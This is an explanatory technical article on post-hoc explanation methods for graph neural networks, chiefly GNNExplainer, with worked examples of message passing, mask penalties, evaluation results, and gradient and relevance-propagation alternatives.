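# Post-hoc explanations of graph neural networks and what they can show about a whole dataset

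## Background: graph neural networks and the levels at which they are explained

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that makes predictions about graphs, which are sets of things and the connections between them. Typical inputs are molecules, citation networks and online discussions, and a typical output is a label, such as whether a compound causes mutations. A GNN doesn't give reasons for its output, so researchers have developed post-hoc explanation methods, which take a trained network and score the parts of one input graph by their importance to one prediction. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best known of these methods. Researchers also pool such scores over many graphs to support statements about a whole dataset. Whether the scores can support such statements depends partly on how the network computes its output and partly on what the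 statement is about.

### Graphs and message passing

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. In a molecular graph, the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds. In the graph of a Reddit thread, the nodes are users, and an edge joins two users if one replied to the other. Each node $v$ has a list of numbers, its feature vector $x_v$. For an atom, this is often all zeros except for a 1 in the position for its element, so a dataset with seven kinds of atom needs vectors of length seven. When nodes have no natural features, researchers often give every node the same vector, so the network can use only the pattern of edges.

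A GNN turns these input vectors into more informative ones by message passing, a step that it repeats layer after layer. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) brought at least eight earlier models under this one description. Within a layer, the current vector of each neighbour of a node yields a message. The layer then aggregates the incoming messages into one vector, usually by adding them, and updates the node's own vector from its old value and that aggregate. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, write a layer in a form close to this one:

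$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \phi\Big(h_v^{(l)},\ \sum_{u \in N(v)} c_{uv}\,\psi\big(h_u^{(l)}\big)\Big), \qquad h_v^{(0)} = x_v$$

Here $h_v^{(l)}$ is the vector of node $v$ after $l$ layers, and $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours. The function $\psi$ turns a neighbour's vector into a message, $c_{uv}$ is the weight on the message from $u$ to $v$, and $\phi$ is the update function. Training adjusts the parameters of these functions, which all nodes share. In some models, the message also depends on the receiving node or the type of edge, and some models replace the sum with a mean or a maximum.

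Three common architectures differ mainly in the weights $c_{uv}$. As an example, the nitrogen atom of a nitro group (NO₂) attached to a carbon ring has three neighbours: two oxygens and one ring carbon.

*How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the graph isomorphism network (GIN), which gives every message the weight 1. A GIN layer adds the three neighbour vectors to $(1+\epsilon)$ times the nitrogen's own vector, where $\epsilon$ is a fixed or learned number, and passes the total through a small neural network.

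The graph convolutional network (GCN) in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) weights the message from node $u$ to node $v$ by $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_u \tilde d_v}$, where $\tilde d$ is a node's number of neighbours plus one, because each node also counts as its own neighbour. For the nitrogen, $\tilde d$ is 4. The ring carbon is bonded to the nitrogen and two other carbons, so its value is also 4, and each oxygen's is 2. Neighbours with more connections get smaller weights, so the carbon's message to the nitrogen is weighted by $1/\sqrt{16} = 0.25$ and each oxygen's by $1/\sqrt{8} \approx 0.35$.

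A graph attention network (GAT) learns how much weight to give each neighbour. In *Graph Attention Networks* (Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues, 2017), the network computes a score for each pair of connected nodes from their two vectors. A softmax then raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the weights over a node's neighbours and the node itself sum to 1. The two oxygens have identical features, so they must receive equal weights in the first layer, but how those weights compare with the carbon's depends on training.

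| Vector that reaches the nitrogen | GIN | GCN | GAT, if the score is 1 for each oxygen and 0 otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring carbon | 1 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| One oxygen | 1 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| The other oxygen | 1 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| The nitrogen itself | 1 + ε | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The choice of weights limits what a network can respond to. Xu and colleagues showed that a sum can preserve the count of each kind of neighbour, whereas a plain mean preserves only proportions, so one carbon and two oxygens look the same as two carbons and four oxygens. They also proved that no message-passing network can separate two graphs that the Weisfeiler–Lehman test fails to separate. This classical test compares two graphs by repeatedly relabelling each node according to its neighbours' labels. A structural difference that the test misses therefore cannot be the reason for any such network's prediction.

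In GIN, every edge has a weight of 1, regardless of the other edges in the graph. Di Mauro and colleagues stress that in GCN and GAT, an edge's weight depends on which other edges exist. Deleting one edge therefore changes the weights on edges that remain.

### Predictions for nodes and for whole graphs

After the last layer, $L$, every node has a final vector. In node classification, the network computes a node's class probabilities from that node's vector alone. Kipf and Welling classified documents in citation networks this way, using a two-layer network and only 20 labelled documents per class. In graph classification, the network predicts one label for the whole graph, such as whether a molecule is mutagenic. A pooling function, also called a readout, first merges the final vectors of all nodes into one vector, often by adding them up, and a classifier then predicts the label from that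 vector.

Each layer carries information across one edge. After the first layer, the vector of an oxygen in the nitro group reflects the nitrogen. After the second, it also reflects the other oxygen and the ring carbon, and only after the third does it begin to reflect the rest of the ring. A node's prediction in a network with $L$ layers thus depends on its $L$-hop neighbourhood, the nodes at most $L$ edges away. Ying and colleagues call the part of the graph that feeds a node's prediction its computation graph, and their method relies on the fact that nothing outside it can affect that prediction. GCN has a small exception at the boundary, because the weights on messages from the outermost nodes include those nodes' own neighbour counts, so an edge that leads one step further out can still change the result.

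Pooling lifts this restriction for graph classification, since every node contributes to the final vector, but each contribution still comes from a limited neighbourhood. Di Mauro and colleagues showed this effect by planting two identical house-shaped patterns in a random graph and training networks to tell whether the distance between the houses was below or above a threshold. GIN's average test accuracy was 0.62 with two layers and 1.00 with five. The shallow networks mostly failed to pick up a pattern that was in the data, so even a perfect explanation of their predictions would be a poor guide to what determines the labels.

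### Post-hoc explanation and self-explaining models

A post-hoc method probes a trained network without changing it, for example by hiding edges and measuring how the output changes. Other researchers build the explanation into the model from the start. *Graph Learning* (2025) describes the usual design, in which a built-in module extracts a subgraph that it treats as most influential, a predictor computes the label from this subgraph, and the two are trained together. The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2020) reserves "interpretable" for models that provide understandable reasons themselves, such as decision trees, and "explainable" for black boxes that post-hoc techniques might make understandable. It notes that other authors use the two words interchangeably.

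Post-hoc methods are attractive mainly because they can explain networks already in use, without changing the architecture or retraining. Their weakness is that they don't guarantee that the explanation matches what the network computes. *Towards Global Counterfactual-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2026) makes a related criticism, arguing that working after the fact limits access to the model's internal decision process. This criticism fits some methods better than others, since several post-hoc techniques in the survey by Yuan and colleagues read the network's parameters or hidden vectors.

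Self-explaining models tie the explanation to the prediction more closely than post-hoc methods do, but they are different models, so their explanations don't help someone understand an existing network. Even when a model first extracts a subgraph and then predicts from it, the prediction can still depend on the rest of the graph. If the extraction module runs message passing and then gives the predictor the resulting node vectors, those vectors contain information from outside the subgraph.

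A GAT computes attention weights anyway, and Veličković and colleagues suggested that analysing them might help interpretability. Ying and colleagues object that an edge has the same attention weight whichever node's prediction is being explained, although the edge may be essential to one node's label and irrelevant to another's. Each edge also has a different weight in each layer, and it is unclear which one to use, so they averaged the weights across layers in their own comparison.

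### What a statement can be about

Whether a method is post-hoc or built in does not determine the scope of its explanations. *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* (2025) observes that most self-explaining GNNs, too, explain individual inputs. To distinguish the possible scopes, it helps to look at the statements people want to make.

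An attribution is a set of importance scores for the nodes, edges or features of one graph. It bears on claims about a single prediction, such as "The network labels this molecule mutagenic because of its nitro group." Yuan and colleagues call this kind of explanation instance-level.

The statement "The network generally labels molecules mutagenic when they contain a nitro group" describes the model's behaviour over many graphs. One can arrive at such a statement by collecting many attributions, or by using a method that searches directly for patterns to which the network assigns a high probability of a given class. Yuan and colleagues call explanations of the second kind model-level. They point out that experts have less to inspect, because they do not have to go through explanations graph by graph, but that the resulting patterns may not exist in the real world.

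The claim that aromatic compounds with a nitro group are more likely to cause mutations is about the data or the world, not a network. Whether it is true depends on labels and laboratory results.

A statement about the model is easy to confuse with a statement about the compounds, because the two are similar when the network is good. Yue, Qu and Gan (2025) stress in *GIN-Graph* that an explanation of a model differs in nature from a description of the dataset, though the two may look alike if the model has learned the dataset's patterns perfectly. Networks are seldom perfect. The graph classifiers that Ying and colleagues explained reached an accuracy of at least 85%, so they could be wrong on up to about one graph in seven. A network can also predict the right label from a feature that merely tends to occur with the nitro group.

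The patterns in a dataset can also differ from those in the world. The label "mutagenic" usually comes from the Ames test, which is described in *SAR Modeling to Predict Ames Mutagenicity Across Different Salmonella typhimurium Strains*. The test uses strains of the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium* that cannot make the amino acid histidine, and a chemical counts as a mutagen if it causes mutations that restore this ability. Some compounds become mutagenic only after an animal's metabolism has altered them, so laboratories normally run the test both with and without rat liver extract. According to *An investigation into pharmaceutically relevant mutagenicity data*, metabolism converts both nitro compounds and amines on aromatic rings into more reactive substances. Yet *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) reports that in a standard set of 4,337 molecules, the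 presence of an amino group (NH₂) has a very low correlation with the label, so someone who knew only that dataset would underrate a real chemical mechanism.

Attributions are first made for single predictions. If removing some edges changes a network's output a great deal, the output is sensitive to that removal. Di Mauro and colleagues caution that this sensitivity does not by itself establish a causal effect in the process that generated the data. Drawing conclusions about a whole dataset from explanations of single graphs requires additional assumptions.

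### Two recurring datasets

Ying and colleagues built BA-Shapes by attaching 80 house-shaped motifs of five nodes each to a random graph of 300 nodes and adding some random edges. The network must classify each node as the top, middle or bottom of a house or as part of the base graph, so the house is the presumed correct explanation.

*NICE* (2026) describes Mutagenicity as a dataset of 4,337 molecular graphs, averaging about 30 atoms each and labeled by whether the compound is mutagenic. Nitro and amino groups are annotated as the correct explanation, although amino groups correlate weakly with mutagenicity.

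Papers disagree about the name of this second dataset. Ying and colleagues call their 4,337 molecules "MUTAG" and cite a 1991 paper by Debnath and others as the source. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) and Di Mauro and colleagues treat MUTAG and Mutagenicity as separate datasets, citing the 1991 paper for the first and a 2005 paper by Kazius, McGuire and Bursi for the second. *MAGE* (2024) uses "Mutag" in a table and "Mutagenicity" in the text for the same 4,337 molecules. The smaller MUTAG has 188 graphs, which *No Metric to Rule Them All* (2025) describes as aromatic or heteroaromatic nitro compounds. If every molecule in a dataset is a nitro compound, the presence of a nitro group cannot distinguish the mutagenic ones from the rest. A finding that a network "relies on the nitro group in MUTAG" therefore means something different for each dataset.

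## How GNNExplainer scores the nodes and edges of one graph

GNNExplainer searches for a small part of a graph from which a trained network still makes the same prediction. It gives each edge a number between 0 and 1 that scales the edge's influence. Gradient descent, which is also used to train neural networks, adjusts these numbers to preserve the prediction while keeping their total small, and the final numbers are the edge scores. Ying and colleagues derived this method from information theory in several steps, some less rigorous than others.

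### The mutual-information objective

Let $G_c$ be the computation graph of the node whose label needs explaining, $G_S$ a candidate subgraph of it, and $X_S$ the features of the subgraph's nodes. Ying and colleagues look for the subgraph that has the highest mutual information with the prediction $Y$:

$$\max_{G_S}\ MI\big(Y,(G_S,X_S)\big) = H(Y) - H\big(Y \mid G=G_S,\, X=X_S\big)$$

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Entropy, $H$, measures that uncertainty, and is 0 when one class has probability 1 and highest when all classes are equally likely. $H(Y)$ is the same for every subgraph because the network is already trained. Maximising mutual information therefore means minimising the conditional entropy, the uncertainty in the network's output when it receives only the subgraph. A limit $K_M$ on the size of the subgraph keeps the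 explanation small.

Entropy is low whenever the network gives one class a high probability, whichever class that is. Suppose a network gives a molecule a 90% probability of being mutagenic, and this probability is 80% on one subgraph and 2% on another. The entropies are about 0.50 and 0.10, so the criterion favours the second subgraph, on which the network gives the opposite label a 98% probability. Ying and colleagues write that the chosen subgraph in effect maximises the probability of the predicted class, but minimising entropy alone doesn't ensure this.

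The information-theoretic approach has another weakness. *Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (Huang, Shirani and Luo, 2023) groups GNNExplainer with methods based on the graph information bottleneck, the principle that an explanation should contain as little information as possible about the graph and as much as possible about the label. The paper proves that for many tasks, including all those in which the graph fully determines the label, this principle can be satisfied trivially by an explanation that encodes the label and is otherwise unrelated to the graph. For example, a few scattered edges could serve as a code for "mutagenic".

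Both problems disappear if the objective is the probability that the network itself assigns to the right class when it receives the subgraph. GNNExplainer's final loss has this form. Huang and colleagues note that earlier researchers adopted it as a computational shortcut without noticing that it also solves these problems.

### From subgraphs to fractional edges

*Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) points out that a graph with $n$ edges has $2^n$ possible subsets of edges. With 30 edges, that is more than a billion, so Ying and colleagues let edges be partly present. The adjacency matrix $A_c$ has a 1 for each pair of connected nodes and a 0 for all others. They replace the subgraph's matrix with a fractional one, $A_S$, whose entries range from 0 to the corresponding entry of $A_c$. The method can therefore weaken existing edges but can't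 add new ones, and gradient descent can change the entries smoothly.

Ying and colleagues interpret each fraction as the probability of keeping that edge, independently of the others. The aim then becomes to minimise the average conditional entropy over random subgraphs $G_S$ drawn from this distribution, $\mathcal{G}$. Computing the average directly would mean running the network on many subgraphs, so they run it once on the average graph, in which each edge has its fractional weight:

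$$\min_{\mathcal{G}}\ \mathbb{E}_{G_S\sim\mathcal{G}}\, H(Y \mid G=G_S) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \min_{\mathcal{G}}\ H\big(Y \mid G=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{G}}[G_S]\big)$$

Ying and colleagues justify this step with Jensen's inequality, which applies to convex functions, those that curve upwards. They write that under a convexity assumption, the expression on the right is an upper bound on the one on the left. Jensen's inequality gives a lower bound instead, and making a lower bound small doesn't guarantee that the quantity above it is small. They also acknowledge that convexity doesn't hold for neural networks. They support the step empirically, reporting that the optimisation often reached good explanations when penalties were added.

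The two expressions can give different values even for a single edge. Suppose the probability of the predicted class is $\sigma(4m-2)$, where $m$ is the fraction of the edge that remains and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function, and the misfit is minus the logarithm of this probability. With half an edge, the probability is 0.5 and the misfit is 0.69. If the edge is instead wholly present half the time and absent otherwise, the probability alternates between 0.88 and 0.12, and the average misfit is 1.13.

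A graph with fractional mask values may be unlike anything in the training data, where edges are usually either present or absent. Yuan and colleagues call this the "introduced evidence" problem, because a mask value other than 0 or 1 may add meaning or noise that the original graph didn't contain. GNNExplainer also treats the mask probabilities as independent, so if either of two nitro groups would be enough for the prediction, the mask can't represent "one or the other, but not both".

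### The loss and its penalties

In the version that Ying and colleagues optimise, a matrix $M$ contains one unrestricted number for each pair of nodes, and the sigmoid turns these numbers into mask values. The main term of the loss is a cross-entropy, which here is minus the logarithm of the probability of the target class $y$:

$$\min_M\ -\log P_\Phi\big(Y=y \mid G = A_c \odot \sigma(M),\ X = X_c\big)$$

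$P_\Phi$ is the probability that the trained network assigns, $X_c$ contains the node features, and $\odot$ multiplies matrices entry by entry. For the mutagenic molecule, the loss is 0.22 for the subgraph where the network gives the predicted class a probability of 80%, and 3.91 for the subgraph where it gives 2%, so the ranking is now correct.

The target $y$ is usually the network's own prediction, but Ying and colleagues also allow the true label, for users who want to know how to get the model to predict a desired class. PyTorch Geometric, a widely used software library for GNNs, implements the method. Its tutorial, *Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, calls the two options "model" and "phenomenon", and describes the second as explaining the phenomenon underlying a dataset. The name "phenomenon" overstates what the second option explains, because the probabilities come from the trained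 network in both cases. The mask identifies edges that support the true label in the network's computation.

The cross-entropy alone gives no reason to remove harmless edges, so the full loss includes penalties. In PyTorch Geometric's code, the part that concerns edges is

$$-\log P_\Phi(y \mid \dots) \;+\; \lambda_{\text{size}} \sum_e m_e \;+\; \frac{\lambda_{\text{ent}}}{n} \sum_e \big[-m_e \log m_e - (1-m_e)\log(1-m_e)\big]$$

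where $m_e$ is the mask value of edge $e$ and $n$ is the number of edges that can affect the prediction. The size penalty makes each edge costly in proportion to its mask value. The entropy penalty is highest at 0.5 and vanishes at 0 and 1, so it favours masks that clearly keep or drop an edge. The default weights are 0.005 for size and 1 for entropy.

The size penalty is a sum over edges and the entropy penalty is an average, so their balance depends on the number of edges. The entropy weight per edge is 0.02 in a graph with 50 edges and 0.001 in one with 1,000, while the size weight per edge stays at 0.005. PyTorch Geometric's documentation suggests adjusting the size weight to the dataset's average number of neighbours per node. In all their experiments, Ying and colleagues used weights of 0.005 for size, 0.1 for features and 0.5 for a penalty based on the graph Laplacian, a matrix that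 combines the edges with each node's number of neighbours. PyTorch Geometric leaves out the Laplacian penalty.

The optimisation starts from small random values of $M$, so all mask values begin near 0.5. Each step runs the network on the scaled graph, computes the loss and changes $M$ slightly to lower the loss, while the network's own parameters stay fixed. Ying and colleagues ran 100 to 300 steps per explanation. PyTorch Geometric defaults to 100 steps with the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.01. Adam typically moves a parameter by no more than about the learning rate in each step. Over 100 steps, an entry of $M$ therefore moves by about 1 at most, and its mask value ends between about 0.27 and 0.73. Under these defaults, a score of 0.7 may belong to an edge whose mask value was still rising when the optimisation stopped.

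### Edge masks, node masks and feature masks

When an edge's mask value is 0, the mask removes the message sent along that edge, but both nodes keep their features. Whether anything else changes depends on where in its computation the layer applies the mask.

The original method learns an edge mask and a feature mask $F$, but no mask for individual nodes. $F$ has one entry for each feature, shared by all nodes, so on a molecule it can show that the feature "is nitrogen" matters but not which nitrogen atom matters.

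Multiplying a feature by 0 is a poor test when 0 is already an informative value. If a feature records an atom's electric charge, for instance, a neutral atom has the value 0, and masking it changes nothing, even if the network relies on the atom being neutral. Ying and colleagues therefore replace masked features with random values:

$$X = Z + (X_S - Z)\odot F$$

Here $Z$ is drawn at random from the feature's values across the nodes. The original value remains where $F$ is 1, and $Z$ replaces it where $F$ is 0. "GNNExplainer: Generating Explanations for Graph Neural Networks" also limits an explanation to five features. PyTorch Geometric's implementation multiplies features by their masks, so it can't assign importance to a value of 0.

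The library has three masks that act on features, all named node masks, although one is the shared feature mask of the original method.

| Mask | Numbers learned | Effect of a value of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Edge mask | One per edge | The edge carries no message |
| Node mask, "object" | One per node | All features of that node become 0 |
| Node mask, "attributes" | One per node and feature | That feature becomes 0 at that node |
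| Node mask, "common attributes" | One per feature | That feature becomes 0 at every node |

Even an "object" mask of 0 leaves the node and its edges in the graph. After the first layer, the node's vector again contains information from its neighbours, which later layers pass on to other nodes. A node can therefore have a low score and still be an essential link between two other parts of the graph.

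Researchers can also derive node scores from an edge mask. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (Longa, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of twelve methods, gave each node the average score of its edges. Suppose the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds of a nitro group score 0.9 and the bond to the ring carbon scores 0.3. Each oxygen then gets 0.9, and the nitrogen gets 0.7. Averaging lowers the scores of well-connected nodes. A node with one edge at 0.9 and nine at 0.1 gets only 0.18. A "node importance" from GNNExplainer may be a directly learned mask or an average over edges, and the two can differ.

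### From scores to a subgraph

Ying and colleagues turned the scores into an explanation subgraph by choosing the highest cut-off that left at least $K_M$ elements and keeping all edges tied at the cut-off. They then kept only the connected piece containing the node whose prediction was being explained or, for a whole graph, the largest connected piece. PyTorch Geometric lets the user keep either a fixed number of top-scoring elements or everything above a fixed value.

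For node classification, restricting the explanation to one connected piece loses little, because messages from a disconnected edge can't reach the node. But in graph classification, separate pieces can all contribute to the prediction through pooling. If a molecule has two distant nitro groups and both score highly, keeping only the largest piece discards one of them, and the explanation would wrongly suggest that the network relied on a single group.

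### A worked example with one edge

The single edge from before also shows how the penalty shapes a score. Let the probability of the predicted class be $\sigma(am-2)$, where $a$ is the strength of the edge's effect and $m$ is its mask value. Leaving out the entropy penalty, the loss is

$$L(m) = -\log \sigma(am-2) + \lambda m$$

Its derivative is $-a\,(1-\sigma(am-2)) + \lambda$. The first part is what a slightly larger mask gains in fit, and the second is what it costs. Setting the derivative to zero gives

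$$m^* = \frac{2 + \ln\big((a-\lambda)/\lambda\big)}{a}$$

If this value falls outside the range from 0 to 1, the best mask is the nearer endpoint. If $a$ is smaller than $\lambda$, the penalty always exceeds the gain, so the best mask is 0.

| Strength $a$ | Penalty $\lambda$ | Probability with the whole edge | Probability without it | Best mask $m^*$ | Probability at $m^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
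| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.12 | 0.59 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

With strength 4 and $\lambda = 0.5$, the edge keeps almost its full weight. Raising $\lambda$ to 3 reduces the edge's score to 0.23, although the network and the graph are unchanged. The originally predicted class then has a probability of only 0.25, so with two classes, the network predicts the other class for the masked graph.

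Doubling the edge's strength from 4 to 8 lowers its score from 0.99 to 0.59. Deleting the stronger edge would reduce the probability more, from 0.998 to 0.12 rather than from 0.88 to 0.12. But half of an edge with strength 8 contributes as much as a whole edge with strength 4, and keeping more than 0.59 of it would improve the fit by less than it would increase the penalty. The score measures how much of the edge must remain, given the penalty, not the size of the edge's effect. Very weak edges score 0 because they improve the fit too little to offset the penalty, and very strong ones can score low because a fraction of them is enough.

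How often this reversal occurs in practice depends on the settings. A $\lambda$ of 0.5 is a hundred times the usual size weight. At the usual 0.005, edges of strength 4 and 8 would both score 1, and only edges stronger than about 9.5 would score lower. The entropy penalty also discourages intermediate scores such as 0.59. It would make the scores of strong edges more alike, but the scores still wouldn't measure the edges' effects.

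Redundant edges cause a different problem. If two edges of strength 4 have the same effect, the probability is $\sigma(4m_1+4m_2-2)$, which depends only on the sum of the two masks. At $\lambda = 0.5$, masks of 0.49 and 0.49 are as good as 0.99 and 0. Two edges with identical roles can therefore get very different scores, and the random starting values partly determine which one scores higher.

### The 2019 evaluation

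Ying and colleagues tested the method on four synthetic node-classification datasets in which they had planted a known pattern, or motif. Besides BA-Shapes, with its houses, these were:

- BA-Community, which joins two BA-Shapes graphs and adds random features, for a total of eight classes
- Tree-Cycles, a binary tree with 80 attached rings of six nodes
- Tree-Grid, the same tree with three-by-three grids in place of the rings

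They treated the edges of the motif as the correct answer and checked whether those edges scored higher than the rest.

One baseline, GRAD, scored edges by the gradient of the network's loss with respect to the adjacency matrix, which measures how much a tiny change in each edge would change the loss. The other, ATT, used the average attention weights of a separately trained GAT, so it explained a different model. Ying and colleagues reported that GNNExplainer outperformed the baselines by 17.1% on average, and by up to 43.0% on Tree-Grid.

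Results in later papers show that these percentages are relative gains in AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen motif edge scores higher than a randomly chosen other edge. Chance level is 0.5. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) lists GNNExplainer's AUC on each dataset, and Huang and colleagues list those of the two baselines. On Tree-Grid, GNNExplainer's 0.875 is 43.0% higher than attention's 0.612. Averaging the relative gains over both baselines and all four datasets gives 17.1%. Against the gradient baseline alone, the average gain is about 13%, mostly from Tree-Grid.

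| AUC | Gradient | Attention | GNNExplainer, 2019 evaluation | GNNExplainer, rerun by Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.882 | 0.815 | 0.925 | 0.742 |
| BA-Community | 0.750 | 0.739 | 0.836 | 0.708 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.905 | 0.824 | 0.948 | 0.540 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.667 | 0.612 | 0.875 | 0.714 |

Huang and colleagues ran GNNExplainer themselves, ten times per dataset on newly trained networks. Its average AUC was much lower, and on three of the four datasets it fell below the figures listed for both baselines. The difference may come from the networks, the settings or the implementation, so the 2019 percentages are best read as the result of one set-up rather than a stable property of the method.

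Ying and colleagues also set $K_M$ to the size of the known motif, so the subgraphs shown in the paper had the right size from the start. The choice mainly affects these subgraphs, since an AUC needs no cut-off. Someone explaining a real prediction doesn't know the right size. For their real datasets, they set $K_M$ to 10.

They inspected examples from those datasets by eye. For a mutagenic molecule, GNNExplainer picked out a carbon ring together with amino and nitro groups. For Reddit threads, which the model had to classify as question-and-answer or discussion, it highlighted two or three users with many connections in question-and-answer threads and tree-like patterns in discussions. Luo and colleagues observe that carbon rings are common in both mutagenic and non-mutagenic molecules, which makes the molecular example less convincing. A ring may help to preserve one prediction without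 being what separates the classes.

### What a score means

A high score means that weakening the edge, with all other edges' scores held fixed, would reduce the predicted probability by more than it would reduce the penalties. The score applies to one network, one graph, one target class and one choice of penalties. It reflects what is enough to preserve the prediction, and the network may use much more than that.

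Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov demonstrated the difference with a counting task in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (2020). Each graph was a star with 6 to 12 outer nodes and coloured edges, and the network had to decide whether one colour, say black, was more common than another, say blue. The trained network was always right, which requires counting the edges of both colours. Yet GNNExplainer recovered only 16.8% of these edges, even with the cut-off that worked best on separate validation graphs. It kept a single black edge, because one black edge and no blue ones still produce the answer "more black". When black wasn't more common, it could drop every edge without changing the answer.

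Schlichtkrull and colleagues call this "hindsight bias". A search that already has the prediction can find a smaller set of edges that produces it than the set the network used. They saw signs of the same problem in a three-layer network that answers questions about text. GNNExplainer assigned only 4.3% of its total score to edges in the bottom layer, but removing that layer reduced accuracy by 26%, compared with 7% for the top layer.

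A low score is harder to interpret than a high one. The edge may be irrelevant, or another edge may provide the same information. It may also count against the prediction, like the blue edges in the counting task. Removing such an edge improves the fit and lowers the penalty, so it gets the same low score as an edge with no effect, even though the network uses it.

Scores from different graphs are not on a common scale either. GNNExplainer solves a new optimisation problem for every prediction, and an edge's score depends on the rest of its graph. In the one-edge example, the $-2$ represents the rest of the graph, which lowers the probability of the predicted class. If the rest of the graph lowered it less, so that the probability was $\sigma(4m-1)$, the best mask at $\lambda = 0.5$ would fall from 0.99 to 0.74, even though the edge's strength would still be 4. Ying and colleagues proposed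 a way to combine explanations into a prototype for a class, but it starts by matching the nodes of the subgraphs. Simply averaging the scores of nitro groups over many molecules would mix differences in the groups' effects with differences in the molecules around them.

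## Other ways to assign importance, and why they give different answers

A GNNExplainer score reflects how much of an edge must remain to preserve the prediction, given the penalties. Other post-hoc methods measure different things, such as the effect of a tiny change to the edge or the edge's share of the output. Two methods can therefore rank the edges of the same graph differently for the same network without either being wrong.

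### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

To score edges with gradients, one puts a gate $m_e$ on each edge that multiplies the messages it carries. All gates equal 1 in the actual graph. An edge's score is the rate at which the network's output $f$ changes as its gate moves away from 1:

$$S_e = \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial m_e}\right| \quad \text{with all gates at } 1$$

As Longa and colleagues note, gradients can score edges only if the network accepts edge weights. Otherwise, one can take gradients with respect to node features and score nodes instead.

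The score measures the effect of a tiny change to an edge, which can differ from the effect of deleting it. In the one-edge example of the previous section, the probability of the predicted class was $\sigma(am-2)$, where $a$ is the edge's strength and $m$ is the fraction of the edge present. With the whole edge present ($m=1$), the gradient with respect to $m$ is 0.42 at strength 4 but only 0.02 at strength 8, because the sigmoid is almost flat there. Deleting the stronger edge nevertheless lowers the probability more, by 0.88 compared with 0.76 for the weaker one. Yuan and colleagues call this problem saturation in their survey.

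Integrated Gradients reduces the problem by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline to the actual input. If the baseline is the graph with all edges switched off, the path opens all gates together, from 0 to 1:

$$\mathrm{IG}_e = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial m_e}\Big|_{\text{all gates}=\alpha}\, d\alpha$$

The edge scores add up to the difference between the output for the full graph and the output without edges, a property called completeness. If the graph has only one edge, its score equals the whole effect of deleting it, so strengths 4 and 8 get scores of 0.76 and 0.88.

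In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over a few points. With two points, at $\alpha = 0.25$ and $0.75$, the edge of strength 8 would get 1.07 instead of 0.88. *A Polynomial Architecture—Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann—Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) removes this error by changing the network. It replaces the usual activation function with $z + \theta z^2$, so a class score becomes a polynomial in the node features. With $L$ such blocks, the derivative along the path has degree at most $2^L - 1$, so $2^{L-1}$ well-chosen points give the exact integral (four points for three blocks). The method requires training a different network, so it doesn't help with one that is already in use.

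Class activation mapping (CAM) is a simpler, related method for graph classification. It scores node $i$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_c^\top h_i^{(L)})$, where $h_i^{(L)}$ is the node's final vector, $w_c$ contains the classifier's weights for class $c$, and ReLU turns negative values into 0. Grad-CAM uses gradients in place of these weights. A node's final vector contains information from its neighbourhood, so a node can score highly because of what surrounds it.

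### Relevance along walks

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the network's output backwards, layer by layer, giving each neuron a share in proportion to its contribution to the layer above. *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (Schnake, Eberle and colleagues, 2020) adapts this idea to graphs. Its method, GNN-LRP, also tracks the route each share takes through the graph.

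The routes are walks. In a network with two layers, "oxygen, nitrogen, ring carbon" is a walk in which the oxygen's features reach the nitrogen in the first layer and the carbon in the second. A walk can also stay at a node for a layer. For a GCN, the rule for one step back along a walk is

$$R_{jKL\dots} = \sum_{k \in K} \frac{\lambda_{JK}\, h_j\, w^{\wedge}_{jk}}{\sum_{J'}\sum_{j' \in J'} \lambda_{J'K}\, h_{j'}\, w^{\wedge}_{j'k}}\; R_{kL\dots}, \qquad w^{\wedge} = w + \gamma\max(0,w)$$

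Capital letters stand for nodes and small letters for the neurons in them. $h_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$, $w_{jk}$ is the weight from neuron $j$ to neuron $k$, and $\lambda_{JK}$ is the weight of the edge between their nodes. The fraction is the share of neuron $k$'s input that comes from neuron $j$. A larger $\gamma$ gives more credit to positive contributions, which makes the scores less noisy. The fractions for each neuron sum to 1, so the scores of all walks add up to the output. A negative score means the walk counts against the prediction.

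Walk scores include information that edge scores lose. Schnake and colleagues trained a two-layer GIN to distinguish graphs grown by two different rules. For a graph of the first class, most of the relevance was on walks that passed through or stayed at the node with the most connections. GNNExplainer's result was consistent with this, but it didn't separate the node's own contribution from that of its links.

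The drawback is that the number of walks grows exponentially with depth. If every node has three neighbours and a connection to itself, a three-layer network has $4^3 = 64$ walks from each node. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* presents polynomial-time algorithms for finding the highest-scoring walks, exactly for walks between neurons and approximately for walks between nodes.

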